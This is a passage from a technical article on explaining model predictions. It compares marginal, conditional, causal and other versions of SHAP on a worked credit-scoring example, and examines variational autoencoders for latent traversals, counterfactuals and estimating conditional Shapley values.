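When debt and late payments were independent, it made little difference which values replaced an absent feature. Suppose instead that they are correlated, so that 45% of applicants have both problems, 45% have neither, 5% have only high debt and 5% have only a late payment. The average score is now 34, and the applicant with both problems scores 26 points above it.

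One option is to use a fixed reference input. If the reference is an applicant with neither problem, then v(none) = 10, v(D) = 30 and v(L) = 20, and the SHAP values are 30 and 20. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this version partly because the analyst can choose a reference that suits the user. For example, a refused applicant cannot become younger, so the analyst can choose a reference applicant of the same age, and age then gets no credit. But the choice may be arbitrary, and a different reference can reverse a SHAP value's sign. In the sickness example, each symptom had a SHAP value of +1 measured from a patient with neither symptom, but has −0.5 measured from the average over four equally common kinds of patient.

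Marginal SHAP averages the model's output over many reference inputs. To compute v(D), it keeps the applicant's high debt and takes the late-payment value from a randomly chosen applicant, regardless of that person's debt. Half of all applicants have a late payment, so v(D) is still 45, and v(L) is still 40. Only v(none) has risen, to 34, which makes the SHAP values 15.5 for debt and 10.5 for the late payment.

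Conditional SHAP samples the late-payment value only from applicants who also have high debt. Since 90% of them have a late payment, v(D) = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57. Similarly, v(L) = 56. Whichever feature is added first now gets most of the credit, because it strongly predicts the other. The SHAP values are 13.5 for high debt and 12.5 for the late payment.

The table adds a variant of marginal SHAP that draws every missing feature separately. It also shows results for a simpler model, 10 + 20D, which ignores late payments and gives the same applicant a score of 30.

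| What replaces an absent feature | Risk score: high debt | Risk score: late payment | 10 + 20D: high debt | 10 + 20D: late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (neither problem) | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Marginal, drawn together | 15.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal, each drawn separately | 17.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 13.5 | 12.5 | 6 | 4 |

Drawing the features separately treats debt and late payments as unrelated, which returns v(none) to 30. The SHAP values then add up to 30, although the applicant is only 26 points above the real average. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this variant produces even more unrealistic inputs, but the analysts in their study rated it the clearest.

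The names don't distinguish these versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional version and notes that other papers use the same words for a marginal one. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages compute marginal values.

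Even TreeSHAP has not always computed the same quantity. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them an early version assumed the feature distribution "generated by the tree", which is neither of the two. Janzing and colleagues note that its developers later changed it to the marginal version. If a paper reports "SHAP values" without further detail, readers may therefore be unable to tell what the numbers measure.

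### Should a feature that the model ignores get credit?

Conditional SHAP gives the late payment 4 points, even though the model doesn't use late payments. Janzing and colleagues consider this a conceptual mistake. A program's inputs cause its output, so the effect of an input is how the output changes when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. Observing a late payment, however, raises the expected score only because it makes high debt more likely. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers entered into the model. This lets us ask what the model would output if someone entered a late payment for a person who never had one, and answer without assuming anything about how debts lead to late payments.

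They also report experiments on linear models in which marginal SHAP was far more accurate than conditional SHAP. They measured accuracy by the distance from wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), which is what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model by definition. The experiments show how far the two versions can differ, but the case for calling the difference an error still depends on the causal argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from such values that it does.

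The result also depends on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. If debt is the only feature included for 10 + 20D, it gets all 10 points, but if the analyst adds late payments, debt's share drops to 6. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a linear model of mortality trained on four features from a survey of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received credit and the other features lost some.

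The best defence of conditional SHAP is that it measures the model's dependence on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the formula. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) interprets its values this way. For example, if the model's score is 10 + 20D, someone who learns only that an applicant has a late payment should raise the score they expect from 20 to 28, even though the formula doesn't include late payments.

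Frye and colleagues supported this interpretation with an experiment on drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs, and then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the original forest. Conditional SHAP values can therefore indicate which features carry information about the outcome when the model predicts well, but they will mislead a user who reads them as a description of the model's formula.

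### Should the model score people who hardly exist?

Marginal SHAP arrives at v(D) = 45 by giving equal weight to high-debt applicants with and without a late payment, although only one in ten high-debt applicants has no late payment. With more features, some of the combinations it uses are impossible. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye and colleagues give an example from census data, in which the calculation can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". They object that the model was not trained on such inputs and that its output for them may be arbitrary.

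They tested the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the cases all the features followed a common pattern, and in the remaining 1% the first five features broke it. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP failed because it mixes values from different cases, which also breaks the pattern and creates new outliers. This is strong evidence against marginal SHAP for tasks that depend on how features fit together, but weaker evidence against it for a credit score in which each feature mostly has its own effect.

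Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal SHAP value for sex averaged zero over the data, while the conditional values barely changed.

A defender of marginal SHAP can reply that the adjusted network may really have stopped using the sex feature and started using others that reveal it. Suppose that debt and late payments always agree. The models 10 + 20D and 10 + 20L then make identical predictions for every real applicant, and conditional SHAP gives each feature 5 points in both models. Only marginal SHAP can show an auditor which feature the lender's program uses. The auditor could check whether late payments act as a substitute for debt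 by measuring the correlation between them directly, an alternative that Chen and colleagues also mention.

The reply does not cover more deliberate deception. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work with models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for every realistic input. The researchers removed that feature from the marginal explanation by changing only the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so the explanation was wrong about every decision that would affect a real person.

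Altering a model where data is scarce can also change its conditional SHAP values. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) altered a biased income model in such regions but kept over 99% of its test predictions the same. The importance of sex fell drastically under the marginal and fixed-reference versions of SHAP, and by more than half under two ways of estimating the conditional version.

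The need for such estimates is a weakness of conditional SHAP. An analyst rarely knows how late payments are distributed among applicants with exactly the same income, age and debt. If every value in an applicant's record is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the applicant. Simple averaging over matching records then gives all the credit to whichever feature comes first, so every feature gets the same share when the credit is averaged over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result in the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise.

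Frye and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to learn the distribution with a generative model related to the VAE, and the other is to train a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the second network fits a finite dataset perfectly, it reproduces the simple averages and their defects. A heavily regularised network might avoid this, but then the explanation depends on how the analyst trained the network.

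### Choosing a version by its purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal SHAP for finding out how a particular model works, and say that someone who uses a model to study the world may prefer conditional SHAP. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the website LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

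Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso model. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP spread credit to correlated genes that Lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well after they replaced Lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist with correlated features may therefore do better to fit a different model than to switch to conditional SHAP.

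The applicant may instead want to know how paying off the debt would change the score. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument concerns only the inputs to the program, and *FADO* (2026) points out that it treats the features as if none of them affected another. But high debt may cause late payments, in which case paying it off would lower the score both directly and by reducing late payments. *Shapley Sets* (2023) finds both versions of SHAP misleading for advice on what to change, since marginal SHAP leaves out the indirect effect and conditional SHAP may recommend changing a feature that has no effect.

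Causal SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead computes v(S) from what would happen in the world if someone changed the features in S. Suppose that high debt causes late payments and that nothing else links the two. Setting D = 1 then makes a late payment 90% likely, so v(D) = 57, while setting L = 1 does not change the debt, so v(L) = 40. The applicant's SHAP values become 21.5 for debt and 4.5 for the late payment. If late payments caused debt, these values would differ, and the lender may not be able to tell from its data alone which is true. *Asymmetric Shapley values* also uses causal knowledge, by giving up symmetry. If the analyst counts only the order in which the cause comes first, and otherwise uses the conditional values, debt gets 23 points and the late payment 3.

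### Attempts at a compromise

Other proposals are meant to keep the marginal version's focus on the model without its unrealistic inputs. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output for each combination of features by the probability of that combination, so rare combinations have little effect. They prove that only this choice of v satisfies a set of properties covering both the model and the data, including robustness to changes where data are scarce. In their test with the altered income model, the value for sex decreased only slightly.

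But the attributions no longer describe the prediction. Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, the lender's applicant would get attributions of 11.5 and 11. These add up to 22.5, the difference between 60 × 0.45 and 10 × 0.45, which is not a number of points on the risk score. Taufiq and colleagues construct a model that uses only one of two features, and a version of this method gives that feature zero because the probabilities exactly cancel its effect. Yeh and colleagues found similar evidence in an image test. When they deleted the pixels with the highest values, the model's output fell faster with ordinary fixed-reference values than with the values from their own method.

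Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which sets features as marginal SHAP does but averages only over inputs inside a chosen region, such as the part of the feature space where real data lie. The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the region includes all four kinds of applicant, ManifoldShap gives the marginal values of 15.5 and 10.5. If it leaves out the 10% of applicants who have only one problem, both features get 12.5. The late payment then gets 5 points in the model 10 + 20D, so a feature that the model ignores can again receive credit. Taufiq and colleagues show that ManifoldShap is less sensitive to correlations than conditional SHAP, but when two features almost always agree, no rule can avoid both unrealistic inputs and this kind of ambiguity.

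*Shapley Sets* avoids some of the ambiguity by crediting groups of features. In the lender's example, high debt and the late payment together get 26 points under both marginal and conditional SHAP, which differ only in how they divide those points. Reporting the total gives the applicant a number that is the same under both versions, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

Chen and colleagues suggest the more ambitious solution of rewriting the model in terms of independent factors that underlie the features. Marginal and conditional SHAP would then agree, and the analyst could change one factor at a time without creating impossible applicants. One factor underlying debt and late payments might be financial strain. Lenders don't record it, so the analyst would first have to learn it from the data.

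## What does a variational autoencoder show about a prediction?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can use a lender's records of debt and late payments to learn a factor behind both, such as financial strain. An analyst can then change that factor and see how the score changes. The result depends on both the lender's model, which produces the scores, and the VAE, which generates the applicants the analyst sees.

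### How a VAE learns its factors

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) builds the VAE from two neural networks. The encoder takes an input x, such as an applicant's record, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent factor. Each factor's value is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The decoder takes the factors, written z, and outputs a probability distribution over inputs. For features coded 0 or 1, it outputs the probability that each feature is 1. Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder.

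Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average over the dataset of

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over draws of z from the encoder's distribution, q(z | x). The second term is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed simple one, p(z). This is usually a standard normal distribution, with all factors independent. For a single factor, the penalty is then

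½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL penalty on a factor is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input, but such a factor carries no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 3.8 nats. A factor is therefore worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than the penalty.

The penalty also makes traversals possible. It keeps the factors of all inputs near the same simple distribution, so most values an analyst picks from that distribution decode into something that resembles the data. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, to encourage each factor to control a different aspect of the data.

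### Moving an applicant along one factor

Suppose again that 45% of applicants have both high debt and late payments, 45% have neither, 5% have only high debt and 5% have only late payments. Because the two problems usually occur together, one factor can help to reconstruct both. A VAE could learn a decoder that gives each problem a probability of about 5% when the factor is low and 95% when it is high. This would reproduce the percentages above almost exactly. An analyst might call the factor "financial distress".

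The table shows the most likely applicant at each step of a latent traversal of this factor, along with that applicant's scores under the lender's model and under the simpler model that ignores late payments.

| Financial distress | Most likely applicant | Risk score | 10 + 20D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Neither problem | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | Neither problem | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Both problems | 60 | 30 |
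| 2 | Both problems | 60 | 30 |

The traversal shows how the model's predictions differ between a typical applicant in distress and a typical applicant who is not, which neither weights nor SHAP values show directly. It also shows only common kinds of applicant, while computing marginal SHAP values requires scoring rare ones.

But the two features change at the same step, so the user can't tell how much of the 50-point rise comes from each. Models of 10 + 50D and 10 + 50L would both produce the same scores as the lender's model in this table. In the last column, the late payment appears just as the score rises from 10 to 30, so the user can't see that the model doesn't use it.

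### Searching for an input that changes the prediction

A traversal can also move towards a chosen prediction. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 40, and the applicant with both problems wants to know what would have to be different to get the loan. *Latent-CF* (2020) describes a simple way to find such a counterfactual: encoding the input, changing the latent factors by gradient descent until the classifier gives the desired class a high enough probability, and decoding the result. It uses an ordinary autoencoder, but the same search works with a VAE. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues see two advantages in searching among latent factors: there are few to vary, and every point decodes into a plausible input.

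For the refused applicant, the search would lower financial distress until the decoder produced an applicant with neither high debt nor a late payment, who scores 10. This is more change than necessary, since removing only the late payment would bring the score to 30, which the lender would accept. The search misses that option because few applicants have high debt without a late payment.

Some methods let the user choose between a small change and a typical result. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) searches along a straight line from the input's latent factors towards the centre of the desired class. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) draws lines to several such centres and shows the user the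 decoded paths. In a loan decision, early points on a path stay close to the applicant's own record, while later points are more typical of accepted applicants. Jiang and colleagues expect the later points to be more likely to remain valid if the lender retrains its model.

*FCx* (2026) avoids the search by training a VAE so that encoding and decoding a refused applicant produces an accepted one. The VAE's training loss has seven parts, one of which depends on the predictive model's output.

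Luss and colleagues make the change easier to describe. Their search penalises removing any attribute from the original image and favours adding as few as possible, so the user can name what would have to be added to the image to change its classification. For images of skin lesions, which had no labelled attributes, they used latent factors they judged interpretable, such as one that turns a light lesion dark.

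Even a good counterfactual does not show how much each of its changes contributed to the new prediction. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) notes that existing methods recommended feature changes without reporting how important each feature was. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's debt, late payments and employer, the employer may have changed only because it tends to vary with the other two.

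### Predicting from the factors

An analyst can also encode every applicant and fit a simple model that predicts the score from the latent factors. Suppose the encoder gives applicants with neither problem a distress of −1, those with both a distress of 1, and those with only one problem a distress of 0. The best linear fit to the lender's score is then

34 + 25 × distress

A user now has one weight to read instead of two. For the common kinds of applicant, the formula gives 9 and 59, close to the 10 and 60 that the lender's model gives. But the formula gives 34 to anyone with a single problem, while the model gives 20 for a late payment and 30 for high debt. Replacing the weight with a SHAP value for distress would not fix this, because the distress factor doesn't distinguish the two problems.

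*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) avoids the approximation by building the classifier into the VAE. The model uses the same latent factors for reconstruction and classification, and each class has a prototype in the latent space. The user can therefore see exactly how the factors lead to the prediction, and the decoder can turn a change in the factors into a counterfactual image. However, because the GdVAE is a new classifier, a lender cannot use it to explain decisions already made with another model.

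### Separating the classifier's factors from style

An ordinary VAE learns factors that help reconstruct the data, whether or not they affect the model the analyst wants to explain. With handwritten digits, many of these factors may control slant and thickness, which a good classifier ignores. *LeapFactual* (2025) adds that generative models trained without class information mix the features that matter to the class with those that don't.

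O'Shaughnessy and colleagues deal with this by dividing the factors into two groups, which they call causal and noncausal. They train the VAE to maximise

I(causal factors; predicted class) + λ × fit to the data

Here the fit is the usual VAE objective. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the causal factors reduces uncertainty about the predicted class. At each training step, they estimate it as follows:

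1. Draw a set of values for the causal factors.
2. Combine it with 25 random draws of the noncausal factors and decode each combination into an image.
3. Run the classifier on the 25 images and average its class probabilities.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of causal values, and compare the averages with one another.

The mutual information is high if each set of causal values leads to one class almost regardless of the noncausal factors, and different sets lead to different classes. If a noncausal factor also changed the class, the averages would be less decisive and the mutual information would fall. Training therefore pushes the differences that affect the classifier's output into the causal factors and leaves differences in style to the noncausal ones.

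O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call this influence causal because changing a causal factor changes the generated image, and the image determines the classifier's output. They acknowledge that mutual information normally measures correlation, and that the causal reading depends on their modelling assumptions, including that the factors are independent. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not apply directly to models such as random forests.

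The objective has a simple solution when the classifier and decoder are both linear and the features are independent normal variables with equal variance. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that, if there is one causal factor, it changes each feature in proportion to that feature's weight, and the noncausal factors change the features only in ways that leave the output the same. In this case, a traversal and a list of weights give the user the same information about the features' relative importance.

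Their next example has an interaction, like the lender's score: the output is high only if two conditions both hold. If λ is small, two causal factors both learn to move the input towards meeting both conditions. If λ is larger, the factors differ more, because that lets them represent the data better. So the explanation depends on λ even when the model is unchanged, much as a LIME explanation depends on the kernel width. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues recommend first measuring how well the VAE can fit the data without any causal factors. They then recommend converting factors to causal ones until the influence stops rising, increasing λ each time to restore the fit.

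### The comparison on 3s and 8s

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. They used one causal factor and seven noncausal ones. Changing the causal factor turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the classifier's output, while slant and thickness stayed the same. Changing the noncausal factors altered the style but not the class.

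They then explained one 3 and one 8 with LIME, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and L2X, a method that learns to select the most informative patches of an image. All four produce maps of the pixels or patches that matter. A map may highlight the left side of a 3, where an 8 would have closed loops. Those pixels would also change if the digit were thicker or tilted, and the map does not show which of these changes the classifier responds to. The traversals show this because the loops close in one sequence and the digit tilts in another.

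This is a sound argument about what the two formats can express, but the visual comparison covers only two images, the first of each class in the validation set. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure the fidelity of the competing methods. They also ran LIME with its default kernel width for images, which can make its weights unstable. The task suits traversals unusually well, because a visible change of shape turns one class into the other and a small VAE can generate both.

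The paper tests its method on a classifier that distinguishes T-shirts, dresses and coats. Randomizing a causal factor lowered the classifier's accuracy considerably, while randomizing a noncausal factor had almost no effect. This mainly confirms that training achieved its objective.

The influence of the causal factors is more informative about fidelity. It reached 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that with an influence this high, someone who knew only the causal factors could predict the classifier's output correctly at least 95% of the time. Few explanation methods come with such a figure. But the calculation uses generated images, so the guarantee does not extend to a real coat with a detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

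*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) builds on this method. It replaces the causal factors with on-off switches, so an explanation can show whether a concept is present. Each switch is paired with a factor for variations of the same concept. Users can also add a term to the objective that favours concepts they would find meaningful.

In other later work, Jiang and colleagues tie the VAE to the classifier to improve counterfactuals, training it on the labels that the classifier predicts instead of the true ones. They report competitive results on eight measures, including closeness to the original input and robustness to small changes in it. Such measures help in choosing among counterfactual methods, but they don't show whether a traversal is more faithful than a SHAP value.

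### Who names the factors?

A VAE provides numbers and generated inputs, but a person has to decide what each factor represents. The name "financial distress" is a guess based on applicants who have both problems. "Carelessness with money" would fit the same two features equally well, but a refused applicant would take it very differently. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactuals for time series, warns that latent factors are abstract and can obscure what a suggested change means, which makes the change hard to act on.

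Labelled data can help interpret a VAE's factors. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) correlated each of the 512 latent factors of a β-VAE for face images with 40 labelled attributes, such as smiling. Each factor's main label was the attribute with the strongest correlation. But with 40 labels for 512 factors, at least one label must apply to 13 or more factors, and a factor that matches none of the attributes still gets the closest one. The lender could not use this method to identify a factor for distress, because it has no label for distress.

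### Different factors for the same data

Suppose a VAE learns two independent, standard normal factors. One is distress, and the other changes only the applicant's age, which the lender's model ignores. If we replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the new factors are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts them back to the original factors will generate the same applicants with the same probabilities.

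The traversals, however, look different. In both, applicants become more distressed and the score rises from 10 to 60, but applicants become older as the sum increases and younger as the difference increases. A user who saw only the first traversal could conclude that the lender penalises old age, and a user who saw only the second could conclude that it penalises youth.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. Any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives that produce the same data, and in each alternative every factor depends on all the original ones. The data alone cannot show which set is right. The network's architecture and the exact form of the penalty may favour one set, but that set is not guaranteed to be the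 one that makes sense to people.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often VAEs find sensible factors in practice. They trained over 12,000 models of six VAE types on seven image datasets with known factors such as shape and position. The type of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated those factors. Type and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. An analyst who trains the same VAE twice with different seeds may therefore get different explanations of the same classifier.

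Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. Settings that did best on one dataset and measure beat or matched randomly chosen settings on others in only 55% of trials. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that the measures do not always agree about which factors are well separated. The datasets were mostly toy images, so the 55% figure may not apply to a lender's records.

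The theorem applies to learning from inputs alone, and Locatello and colleagues recommend stating explicitly any supervision that helps to choose among the possible factors. When the goal is to explain a classifier's predictions, the classifier itself can provide that supervision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' objective, with a single causal factor, would resolve the example above. Mixing age into the causal factor would make it less informative about the lender's decision, so age would be placed among the noncausal factors.

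With two or more causal factors, the mutual information can separate them from style, but it doesn't determine how to divide them from one another, because it stays the same if they are mixed together in a reversible way. Separating them from style may be enough for a user who only wants to know which aspects of an image the classifier ignores.

### What the decoder leaves out

A VAE cannot explain how a model responds to inputs that its decoder does not produce. In the lender's example, one applicant in ten has only one problem. The encoder places such a person near the middle of the distress factor, where a tiny change in the factor determines whether the decoder's most likely applicant has neither problem or both. An applicant with high debt alone scores 30, but the explanation would start from an applicant who scores 10 or 60.

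Analysts can detect this by comparing the model's predictions for the real input and its reconstruction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did a similar check, measuring their classifier's accuracy on reconstructed images. They also tested a VAE that was too small, with 8 filters per layer instead of 64. The causal factors still changed the class and the others didn't, but the generated clothes looked little like the real ones. So a VAE can separate the factors properly and still be a poor basis for an explanation.

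VAEs may work less well on tables than on images. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of VAE on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. Roy and colleagues moved each factor through its usual range and measured the average change in the decoder's output. For the β-VAE, the change was 0.043 on tables and 0.133 on images. These figures depend on how the features and pixels are scaled, but the researchers also found that factors had less effect where reconstruction was worse (correlation −0.89). If changing a factor barely alters the generated applicant, the score will barely move either, and a user may wrongly conclude that the lender's model is insensitive to that factor.

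Moving a factor too far can also exaggerate its effect. Analysts often move every factor from −3 to 3, but Roy and colleagues point out that some factors vary much less in real data. If a factor's standard deviation is 0.1, this range extends 30 standard deviations in each direction, so the generated inputs are extrapolations and the factor's effect looks about ten times as large as it should.

A larger VAE and an objective tied to the classifier can reduce these problems. For the lender's risk score, such an objective would favour separate factors for debt and late payments, because applicants with only one of the two get different scores from those with both. For 10 + 20D, it would not favour separate factors. Once a causal factor determines debt, separating out late payments doesn't increase that factor's influence on the score, so debt and late payments can still change together in the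 traversal. To find out that the model ignores late payments, the user has to look outside the traversal, for instance at a real applicant with high debt and no late payments, who also scores 30.

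## Can a variational autoencoder be combined with SHAP or with linear weights?

A latent traversal changes debt and late payments together, so it can't show how much of a score each one accounts for. SHAP values divide the score between them, and a VAE can supply the realistic values that the conditional version of SHAP needs for absent features. An analyst can also compute SHAP values for latent factors instead of features, or use a learned encoding to give each applicant their own linear weights.

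### Filling in absent features

To explain the score of the applicant with both problems, conditional SHAP requires v(D), the average score of applicants with high debt. With two yes-or-no features, the lender can calculate this from its records, but with many features, too few records match. An ordinary VAE doesn't solve this because its encoder requires a complete record.

Frye and colleagues add a second encoder, the masked encoder, which reads only the known features. Training repeats these steps:

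1. Take a record and hide a random selection of its features.
2. The full encoder reads the whole record and outputs a distribution over the latent factors, q(z | x).
3. The masked encoder reads only the visible features and outputs its own distribution, r(z | visible features).
4. The decoder tries to reconstruct the record from factors drawn from the full encoder's distribution.

The networks learn to maximise

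E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ r(z | visible features)) − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first and last terms are those of an ordinary VAE. The middle term penalises the masked encoder when its output differs from the full encoder's. If only high debt is visible, the masked encoder has no direct information about whether the applicant also pays late, so its output has to cover both kinds of applicant in roughly the right proportions.

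In *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models with Dependent Mixed Features*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) use a similar network, a VAE with arbitrary conditioning, which other researchers had designed to fill gaps in incomplete data. Its decoder reconstructs only the hidden features and receives information about the visible ones through connections that bypass the latent factors. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, so every subset comes up equally often. One network can therefore handle all subsets, while a competing method based on decision trees has to fit a new model for each.

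After training, the analyst no longer needs the full encoder. To estimate v(D), the analyst keeps the applicant's high debt, draws 250 sets of latent factors from the masked encoder, and decodes each into a value for late payments. The lender's model scores the 250 completed records. If 225 of them include a late payment, their average score is 57, which is the correct v(D) when 90% of high-debt applicants pay late. The analyst repeats this for every subset and puts the averages into the usual Shapley formula. The applicant sees +13.5 for debt and +12.5 for the late payment, and can't tell from the explanation that a VAE was used.

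### When the VAE is the better estimator

Olsen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the true conditional SHAP values. The features followed a skewed distribution with moderate dependence, and the model being explained was a random forest of 500 trees. The table gives the mean absolute error of the SHAP values, averaged over 20 repetitions for the tests with 5 and 10 features and over 10 repetitions for the rest.

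| Features | Training records | Marginal sampling | Assuming a normal distribution | Decision trees | VAE | VAE trained on selected subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.049 | – |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.024 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.046 | – |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.022 | – |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
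| 100 | 5,000 | 0.244 | 0.056 | – | 0.102 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.248 | 0.056 | – | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 0.860 | 0.161 | – | 0.518 | 0.184 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.877 | 0.166 | – | 0.689 | 0.147 |

A network with 18,724 parameters does surprisingly well with 100 records. Olsen and colleagues point out that 10 features give 1,024 ways to hide parts of each record, so the network trains on far more than 100 different examples.

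With 50 or more features, the ordinary VAE does worse than other methods. A model with 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, too many to evaluate, so the analyst computes SHAP values from a sample of 1,000. If the VAE is trained on all subsets, nearly all of its training is on subsets that the calculation never uses. Olsen and colleagues instead hide only the combinations that the calculation will use. With 250 features and 25,000 records, this cuts the error from 0.689 to 0.147. With 10,000 records, however, the much simpler method of assuming a normal distribution still does better, even though these data are not normally distributed.

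Marginal SHAP is a different quantity from conditional SHAP, so the column for marginal sampling does not show a failed attempt to compute conditional values. In one test in *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026), a marginal method had an error of 0.00 against the true marginal values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. The table is therefore useful only to someone who has already decided to use conditional SHAP.

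Simple estimators are also more accurate when features are nearly independent. Olsen and colleagues explained a linear model with two numerical features, two categorical ones and 1,000 training records, varying the correlation between the features. At zero correlation, marginal sampling had an error of 0.029 and the VAE 0.077, because the VAE has to learn from limited data that the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, marginal sampling had an error of 0.354, the VAE 0.079 and decision trees 0.115.

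*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) is a wider comparison that used eight features and mostly 1,000 training records. When the features followed a normal distribution, methods that assumed one were usually the most accurate. On skewed data, the VAE was generally second only to a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution. This is a good result for the VAE, because in practice analysts don't know the correct distribution.

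### Estimating the average score directly

An analyst who wants only v(D) can train a regression model to predict the lender's score from debt alone, without generating applicants. The model's prediction is an estimate of v(D). Frye and colleagues' second network does this for all subsets of features at once.

They compared it with their VAE on real data, where the true SHAP values are unknown. As a substitute, they measured the average squared difference between v(S) and the model's prediction from the complete record. Even a perfect estimate of v(S) has some error on this measure, since a few features rarely determine the prediction. For the data on drug use, though, Frye and colleagues could calculate the minimum:

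| Method | Error on the drug data |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0.0634 |
| VAE | 0.0536 |
| Second network | 0.0441 |
| Best possible | 0.0436 |

The VAE removed about half of the avoidable error, and the second network removed nearly all of it. The second network also did better on the other three datasets and needed about a tenth as many calls to the model being explained.

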